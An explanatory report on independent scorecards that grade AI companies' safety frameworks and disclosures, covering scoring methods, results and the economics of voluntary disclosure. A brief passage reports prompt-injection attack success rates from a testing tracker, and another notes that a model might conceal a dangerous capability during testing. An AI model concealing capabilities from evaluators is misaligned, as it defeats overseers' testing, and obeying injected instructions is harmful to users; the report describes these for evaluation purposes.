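# Independent scorecards of AI developers' safety disclosures, and whether they outlast mandatory reporting

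## What the scorecards are and why outsiders began grading AI companies

Scorecards of AI safety disclosures are published comparisons that score or grade several AI companies on stated criteria. University groups and nonprofits have produced them since 2023. They cover companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The graders have no legal power over these companies and work mostly from what the companies publish.

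The scorecard format comes from the social sciences. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest scorecards, describes an index as a way to measure something too broad to measure directly. The grader splits a quality such as transparency into many small items that a reader can check, called indicators, then adds them up and ranks the companies on the total. One indicator might be whether a company discloses the size of its model, and another whether it publishes its incident-reporting policy. The United Nations ranks countries this way with its Human Development Index. If a grader repeats the exercise, each dated release is called an edition.

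### What the graders read

The most important document is the safety framework, a company's written policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first such policy appeared that September. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

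In most frameworks, the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for it, and commits to stronger safeguards (or to a halt) once a model has it. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR analysed, one capability threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

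While a framework contains a company's promises about its models in general, a system card, also called a model card, reports on a single model. The company publishes the card with the model and describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, and tested whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. A grader can compare such results with the thresholds in the framework if the company has published both.

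Graders also look at incident disclosures, meaning a company's public accounts of events in which its systems caused or nearly caused harm, and its stated policy on whom it will notify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has one indicator for the policy and the reporting record, and a newer one for how the company responded to the harm.

Graders also survey companies for information that isn't in public documents. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Five companies answered. The institute publishes the answers in full and counts participation as a separate indicator, so a company that ignores the survey can lose credit both for not participating and for the information it didn't provide.

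### Grading, testing and auditing

Grading a company's disclosures is easy to confuse with testing its models or auditing the company, and press coverage of a "safety grade" does not always make the difference clear. A grader reads what the company has written, a tester runs the model, and an auditor goes inside the company, under a contract or a legal mandate, to check its records and conduct against a standard.

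Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests models on the 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. Within 15 attacks, the testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, a difference that nobody could have learned from the two companies' policies.

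Auditing of frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) has barely begun. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that the White House's SI Force had given these developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The three activities can produce opposite results for the same company. A developer might earn high marks for a candid and thorough system card about a model that is easy to misuse, while another might run excellent internal controls and publish nothing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* tells buyers of AI products that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use. One of the six domains of the Future of Life Institute's index does include benchmark results from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, among others, and several more draw on press reports.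 But the institute ran none of those tests for the index, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Graders had something to grade because companies had made promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies would

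- attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, and let outsiders do so too;
- share information about dangers with governments and with one another;
- guard their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy of the model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
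- study risks to society;
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep or break the other seven in private, and outsiders could not tell which. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says the basic design flaw was that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises or tell the public about them. It also finds the wording too vague to determine when a company had done enough. The scope changed between July, when the text covered models more powerful than any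 then on the market, and September, when it covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Outsiders who tried to check the promises had little to go on. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 on all 16 signatories. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the search had found too little public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored the same as one with none.

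The second round of promises dealt directly with publication. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, the framework would state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments.

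There was already reason for doubt. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Seoul commitments did lead to published frameworks. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a list of signatories that includes IBM, Mistral and Samsung, but none of the three is among METR's twelve.

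The twelve companies that did publish followed no common format. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that manipulate people or depart from their developers' intentions, whereas Cohere's covers malware, sexual exploitation of children, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. To find out which company had promised more, a reader would have had to read all twelve frameworks and devise a common standard for comparing them.

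No authority took on that job. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the UK's AI Safety Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, analysed what the frameworks had in common. All three described the frameworks without scoring them.

### The main scorecards

Outsiders supplied the missing standard for somewhat different reasons. Bommasani and colleagues saw AI developers repeating the pattern of social media companies, which had disclosed little about how they moderated content and shared user data, so that the public learned the details only after the damage. The Future of Life Institute more openly aims to change companies' behaviour. In a summary of its index, it argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that visible, comparable grades create reputational pressure in the other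 direction. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, took its standard from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Grader and scorecard | What the grader scores | Form of the score | First edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, Foundation Model Transparency Index | What developers disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use | Points out of 100 | 2023 |
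| Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch | What companies do to avert catastrophic risks | Percentage | 2024 |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues), framework ratings | Safety frameworks | Percentage | 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Safety practices in six domains, from documents, a survey and outside benchmarks | Letter grade | 2024 |
| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | Public evidence that companies kept the 2023 promises | Percentage | 2025 |

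### Why silence ought to be expensive

According to a well-known argument in economics, now called unraveling, none of these graders should have been necessary. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both presented versions of it in 1981.

Suppose four firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers will pay a firm exactly what they believe its quality to be, and they assume that a silent firm's quality is the average for all silent firms.

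If all four firms start out silent, buyers value each at the average, (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. Firms 3 and 4 would be valued at 3 and 4 if they published, so they do. Buyers then see that only firms 1 and 2 are still silent and value them lower.

| Firms still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

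Firm 1 can stay silent if it likes. It makes no difference, because everyone has worked out what it is.

The same argument holds for any number of firms. If the firms in a silent group differ, the best one is better than the group's average, so it gains by disclosing. The next best firm then has the same reason to disclose. This continues until only the worst firm is left, or several that are equally bad, so full disclosure follows without a law or a grader.

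If this carried over to AI, the company with the strongest safety work would publish it, its nearest rival would have to follow, and customers would assume the worst of any company without a framework. The prediction has some support, since several leading developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required them to. But the unraveling stopped well before it reached the companies with the weakest safety work, for reasons the example makes fairly clear.

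### Where the argument breaks down for AI

Disclosure informs buyers only if false claims can be caught. If firm 1 can announce a quality of 4 without being caught, every firm will announce a 4, and buyers will ignore the announcements and go back to assuming 2.5 for everyone. AI safety claims are somewhat more informative, since false statements carry legal and reputational risks, but they are hard to check. In a safety framework, a developer promises how it will act in situations that may not have arisen yet, and iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

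The developer may not know the truth either, so its system card can be sincere and still be wrong. In the example, each firm knows its own quality, but Stelling and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can improve unpredictably and that a system might conceal a dangerous capability during testing.

Then there are the readers. Unraveling needs buyers who notice a blank and think the worse of the firm that left it. Suppose instead that three buyers in four take in whatever firms publish but draw no conclusion from silence, and go on valuing a silent firm at the overall average of 2.5. The fourth buyer remains suspicious. Once firms 3 and 4 have published, a silent firm earns

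0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 2.25

on average. Firm 2 would get only 2 by publishing, so it keeps quiet alongside firm 1, and both do better than they deserve. Few customers of AI companies are likely to read a dozen safety frameworks side by side and notice what is absent from the ninth. Many have little reason to care, because the harms at issue (a biological attack, for example) would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. In the model buyers pay for quality. A firm that buys a coding assistant pays for code.

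Disclosure also has costs. If publishing costs each firm 1.2, in the same units as quality, and all the buyers are suspicious again, firm 4 still publishes, because it nets 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, more than the 2.5 it would get by staying silent. The three silent firms are now worth 2 on average. Firm 3 would net only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the process ends with one firm publishing and three silent. Firm 3 is a good firm, so buyers who take its silence as an admission of the worst are mistaken.

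Disclosure has some real drawbacks for AI companies. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues add that a developer may lack the authority to release some relevant information on its own, including information it has shared with governments or other companies. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's reason for it is sound or just convenient. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware and how its training data was constructed. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies often defend such silence by saying that the information is proprietary or that sharing it would endanger the public.

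### What a scorecard can repair

A scorecard most helps inattentive readers, because they no longer have to notice what a company left out. The grader reads all the documents, asks the same questions of each company, and records a zero where a company has left blank something its competitor disclosed. In the example, the scorecard doesn't have to reach every buyer. If a share *n* of buyers draws no conclusion from silence, a silent firm earns 1.5 + *n* once firms 3 and 4 have published, so firm 2 prefers to publish when *n* falls below 0.5. A scorecard that reduced *n* from 0.75 to 0.4 would be enough to make firm 2 publish.

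The buyers in the example could also be employees, investors or legislators, and graders probably hope to have an effect more through these groups. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But a scorecard only directs attention, so if its readers have no power over the company or do not mind a low grade, the company loses little by staying silent.

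A grader can do less about disclosure costs. In the example, a disclosure cost of 1.2 keeps three firms silent even when every buyer is attentive, so more attention would not change their decision. A grader can, however, help expose companies that exaggerate these costs. If one developer publishes detailed capability thresholds and comes to no harm, its rivals will find it harder to claim that publication is impractical, an effect that Stelling and colleagues list among the benefits of comparison. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose at least somewhat more without sacrificing money, reputation or security. Where disclosure would really harm security, the grader must either drop the indicator or mark companies down for sensible secrecy. The Future of Life Institute leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies so rarely disclose it.

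A scorecard can't prove that a company's safety claims are true. A grader can catch a company that contradicts itself or that a journalist has contradicted, and can give credit to a company that lets outside experts test its models before release, but someone else has to do the testing. Until someone does, a grader who makes readers more attentive also makes a well-written but unverified claim more valuable to the company that publishes it.

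## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what a company discloses, not how good its safety practices are. A company would get the same point for fully describing a careless practice as for fully describing a careful one. This narrow focus makes the grading easier to check, because two people who read the same document should agree on whether a fact is in it.

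The graders, mostly researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes how they produced the third edition over about a year.

### From 100 indicators to a score

The team began by writing 100 indicators, which outside reviewers and an advisory board then commented on. The indicators fall into three domains:

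- upstream (34 indicators): what went into building the model, such as data, human labour, computing power and energy;
- model (30): the model's properties, capabilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it;
- downstream (36): who uses the model and for what, which uses the company forbids, and how it watches for trouble after release.

Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit, so a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Disclosing how much water a training run consumed counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests. Roughly a quarter of the indicators deal with risks, safeguards, incidents and oversight.

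In late April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, looking for developers of prominent models with some variety in country and type of business. It ended up scoring 13 of them, each on a single flagship model, such as o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic.

After the evidence was collected, two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, making 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores, even if it had declined to take part, and had a week to send a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings.

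At this stage, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points. The average final score was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it came from the exchange with the graders. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells to businesses, gained 19 points. Companies with staff to spare for the correspondence had an advantage, and Wan and colleagues accept that the scores partly reflect effort.

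In December the team published the scores together with a report on each company, which contains the evidence and the reason for each decision.

### What earns the point

One safety indicator concerns bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find flaws. A company gets the point if it runs a public bounty or reward programme that covers its flagship model. OpenAI described its programme at length and got the point. Anthropic also had a bounty but did not get the point because it did not disclose the key terms. Presumably, a researcher who knows only that a bounty exists can't tell whether it is worth taking part. This was one of only two indicators on which OpenAI scored and Anthropic did not.

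To satisfy the risk evaluation indicator, a company must test its model for risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out. IBM published scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information (higher is better). Four of the 13 companies satisfied this indicator. Only IBM earned the separate point for publishing the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the tests.

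Small differences in wording can decide a point. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index, explains the graders' reasoning. Anthropic had written that it cleaned and filtered its training data with several methods, "including deduplication and classification". The graders gave no point because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete, and because they found "cleaning" and "filtering" too broad. Their example answer lists six specific steps.

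Anthropic received the point for disclosing how it acquired its data because it named web crawling, third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. OpenAI described the data behind o3 in a fairly similar sentence but received zero for it in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, probably because its list begins with "including" and mentions neither crawling nor model-generated data.

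A company can also earn the point without disclosing the information if it gives an acceptable reason. A company that trained its model on rented computers and does not know how much energy they used gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know. A company can also get the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Anthropic called the prices it pays for licensed data proprietary but did not claim that its contracts required secrecy, and the graders did not give it the point.

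### Where the evidence came from

For the 2023 edition, the graders searched the internet themselves, following a fixed protocol, and scored ten companies on what they found. The companies could contest the results before publication.

A year later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write the reports. The researchers worried that their own search had missed information, and they wanted companies to state the facts outright. Searching had also been laborious. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 agreed.

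The new method also made a company's score depend partly on its willingness to answer questions. In 2023 scores were based mainly on what was already public, but in 2024 a company could also earn points for facts it published for the first time in its report.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, 30% of the companies they contacted in 2025 agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer (a company that builds models for businesses) took part. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

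Scoring only the companies that volunteered would have left out Anthropic, xAI and every Chinese developer. So the graders went back to searching for disclosures by Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, this time with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's own sites and read the PDFs it found there.

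Wan and colleagues compared the agent's findings with their own. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the humans had found on 8. It did best on downstream indicators, where the relevant facts are scattered across many pages, and worst on upstream ones, which require close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the team reviewed everything the agent found, and people made all the scoring decisions.

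The comparison showed that a team of specialists, searching carefully, had overlooked useful information on 8 to 17 indicators for each company. If the 2023 search for the first edition missed as much, some of the later rise in scores came from companies pointing to information that was already public in 2023. Companies could contest their scores that year, which would have corrected some of these omissions, but probably not all.

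### The scores

The table gives the scores of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. The averages in the bottom row cover every company in each edition, including several that the graders dropped before 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
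| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The company satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, which cover data, computing power, energy and similar topics, while Anthropic satisfied 3 and Mistral none. These indicators account for 31 of the 49 points between IBM and Anthropic, so the total score can mislead a reader who cares mainly about safety. On the five indicators about safeguards built into the model, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored four. On the five about risks, IBM scored five, and Anthropic, OpenAI and AI21 Labs each scored three.

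Fewer of the 13 companies met the more demanding safety indicators. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only four published test results at release. Eight listed their safeguards, and three published evidence on how well these worked. Seven disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

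The suggestion fits the economics of disclosure rather well, since we would expect this pattern if readers punish obvious silence and ignore other differences in disclosure. But large developers also face similar lawsuits and guard similar secrets, which could produce similar scores even if none of them cared about its rank. Meta, the top scorer in 2023, also let its score fall by almost half in 2025, which suggests that it didn't strongly fear a low rank.

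### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The graders' institute, Stanford HAI, announced the third edition under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score had fallen from 58 to 41, but mostly because the graders scored a different set of companies.

The nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions saw their average fall from 55 to 49. The rest of the drop in the overall average came from changes in which companies were scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22, replaced five developers that had averaged a little over 60 in 2024.

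The 6-point drop averages two gains and seven losses. IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, while the other seven companies all lost points, and the average of those seven fell from 54 to 39. It is hard to tell how much of that fall came from a change in what the companies disclosed.

The graders changed most of the indicators for the 2025 edition. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revisions, mergers or splits of old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Under the new ones, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Some indicators became more lenient. For example, a company now had to name only its five largest data sources.

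Anthropic and Mistral also lost the benefit of writing their own reports. The seven companies that wrote reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer. To estimate how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. On these, the report-writers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a proportionally much smaller gap, so not writing a report seems to lower a company's score by itself.

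There were real losses of information as well:

- AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained its 2024 flagship on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), and had given figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these for its 2025 flagship.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. In 2025 it named nobody.
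- Meta had set out the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice. It published no equivalent for Llama 4, and no technical report either.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had explained how reviewers and automated classifiers detect misuse, and how the company warns, suspends or bans repeat offenders. The card for o3 had much less on the subject.

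In most of these cases the company released a new model and told the public less about it, without retracting anything it had already disclosed. Mistral is an extreme example. The graders scored it in 2024 on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, which is closed. Its 37-point drop is partly due to that change of strategy and partly due to the switch from its own report to one the graders wrote.

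The average score on the nine unchanged indicators would be the clearest measure of the decline. Wan and colleagues used those indicators to look for changes in what companies wrote, but they give examples and no average, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from stricter grading and how much from greater secrecy. For Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, the drops are large and the examples concrete, so new indicators are unlikely to explain all of the decline. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, which new indicators alone could easily explain.

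### What grading drew out of companies

The best evidence that the index changes what companies disclose comes from 2024, when companies gave the graders previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha earned about half of their points from such information.

This is stronger evidence than the rise in the average from 37 to 58, which was partly due to the new method and the new mix of companies. The 16.6 figure counts facts that companies disclosed in reports answering the graders' questions. The companies might have published some of these facts anyway, but probably not all of them within the same few months.

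Some of the disclosures were easy to make, such as several companies' statements that they used no human labour to create training data. Other companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used to train their flagship models, which developers tend to keep secret. Companies' scores also rose by very different amounts, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

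The 2025 index shows some sign of the same effect in disclosures about the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues had given 11 of 16 companies a zero on this topic, while 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their measures against theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different companies and use different criteria.

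Bommasani and colleagues cite a similar, older case from face recognition. In 2017, researchers tested three companies' systems and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, but two systems that the researchers had not tested before had gaps about as large as those of the first three in 2017. This suggests that the companies improved because the researchers had named them, and not simply because the technology had got better.

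### Why the gain did not last

The simplest explanation is that the 2024 gain depended on companies taking part, and many stopped. When a company writes no report, the graders can find only what is already public. On 59% of the upstream indicators in 2025, only companies that had written their own reports scored.

Disclosures also go out of date. A company earns its points for one model, and when it replaces that model, it decides again what to reveal. It has no obligation to match its earlier disclosures, so a grader can persuade a company to disclose something one year and fail to persuade it the next.

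Meanwhile, disclosure had probably become riskier for developers. They were fighting copyright lawsuits over their training data, which gave them good reason not to publish a list of their sources. Anthropic settled one of these lawsuits for $1.5 billion in 2025. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors copy its approach and attackers find weaknesses.

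IBM's score of 95 is evidence against such arguments, but not conclusive evidence, because IBM had less to protect. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, a tiny fraction of what the leading developers spend. IBM also had customers who wanted the information. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points, against 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to read the documentation, and IBM advertises its models on trust and governance.

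This is about the closest the index comes to showing the attentive buyers that the economic argument for voluntary disclosure depends on. But four companies is a small sample, and Amazon scored only 39. One company that refused to take part claimed that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to enterprises.

### A comparison with AI agents

The AI Agent Index, which researchers published in February 2026, covers 30 agents. These are products built on top of models to carry out tasks with little supervision, for instance by operating a web browser. The researchers found formal safety documents for four of the 30.

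Four is also the number of companies, out of 13, that published risk evaluations at release in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the two figures measure different things, and agents are newer. Many agents also run on a model that another company developed, and that model's system card need not cover what the agent can do with access to a customer's files or accounts. A developer could score well on the index and still sell an agent that has no safety document of its own.

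## How SaferAI scores written safety policies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers existing models, so its graders can look for facts. A safety framework consists mostly of promises about the future. A grader can check how much the company has promised and whether outsiders could tell if it broke a promise, but not yet whether it will keep its promises.

In December 2025, SaferAI published a study that grades frameworks this way, and it revised the study in 2026. In the revised version, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. They published each score with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and advice on how to improve. The frameworks run to just over 100 pages, and the commentary on them is more than 100,000 words long.

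### What counts as a promise

*Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings, which drew on everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, which commit companies to ongoing practices, whereas a research paper shows only what a company did once. The earlier method also favoured companies that publish a lot.

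The narrower scope can lead to scores that look harsh. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Anthropic's framework does not promise this, so SaferAI gives the company 0% for it.

A company also gets more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it had written only "we may notify". Its scores for incident procedures and information sharing fell, although xAI might have behaved the same way under either text.

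SaferAI does not score companies without a framework. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed. So Cohere comes last with a weak framework, while Mistral, which promised a framework but did not publish one, is missing from the ranking. Stelling and colleagues name the missing companies in a footnote, but a reader who sees only the ranking has to notice their absence unaided.

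### The criteria and the scale

The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The proposal centres on a chain of commitments. The company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage. Because nobody can measure that risk directly, the company picks a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and sets a threshold for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the safeguards must meet their own threshold, called a key control indicator. For example, fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them may succeed. If the company can't meet that requirement, it stops development or deployment until it can.

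The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Parts and their weights within the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, modelling how risks lead to harm 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

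The scorers choose from seven values for each criterion:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive treatment, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

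The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here *s* is the company's score on a criterion and *w* is the criterion's share of the total, which is the criterion's own weight multiplied by the weights at every level above it. Two criteria on outside verification work differently, because a company's verification score replaces its average on the neighbouring criteria if the verification score is higher. A company can therefore make up for a vague description of its safeguards by letting independent experts check them.

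### From a sentence to a score

One criterion is whether the company has defined a risk tolerance, at least in words. Amazon's framework has no explicit tolerance. The closest thing is a statement that its thresholds describe model capabilities "within specified risk domains that could cause severe public safety risks". Amazon then describes a threshold for each domain, and the one for weapons is a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

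The scorers accepted this as an implied tolerance and gave it 25%. They wanted Amazon to say how much harm it would accept and at what probability, separately from the capabilities that trigger safeguards.

The criterion is one of three with equal weight under "risk tolerance is defined". That group makes up 80% of the part on setting a tolerance, which is 35% of its dimension, which is 25% of the total. The criterion's weight is therefore

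0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 1/3 = 0.0233

and Amazon's 25% contributes 0.0233 × 25 = 0.58 percentage points to its overall score of 18%. Meta scored 75% on the same criterion, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. That contributed 1.75 points.

The weights reflect SaferAI's view of what matters. Covering the main known risks is worth 5% of the total score, and a policy of pausing development is worth 3.25%. A promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which no company made, is worth less than 0.2%.

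### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
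| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still a conflict of interest.

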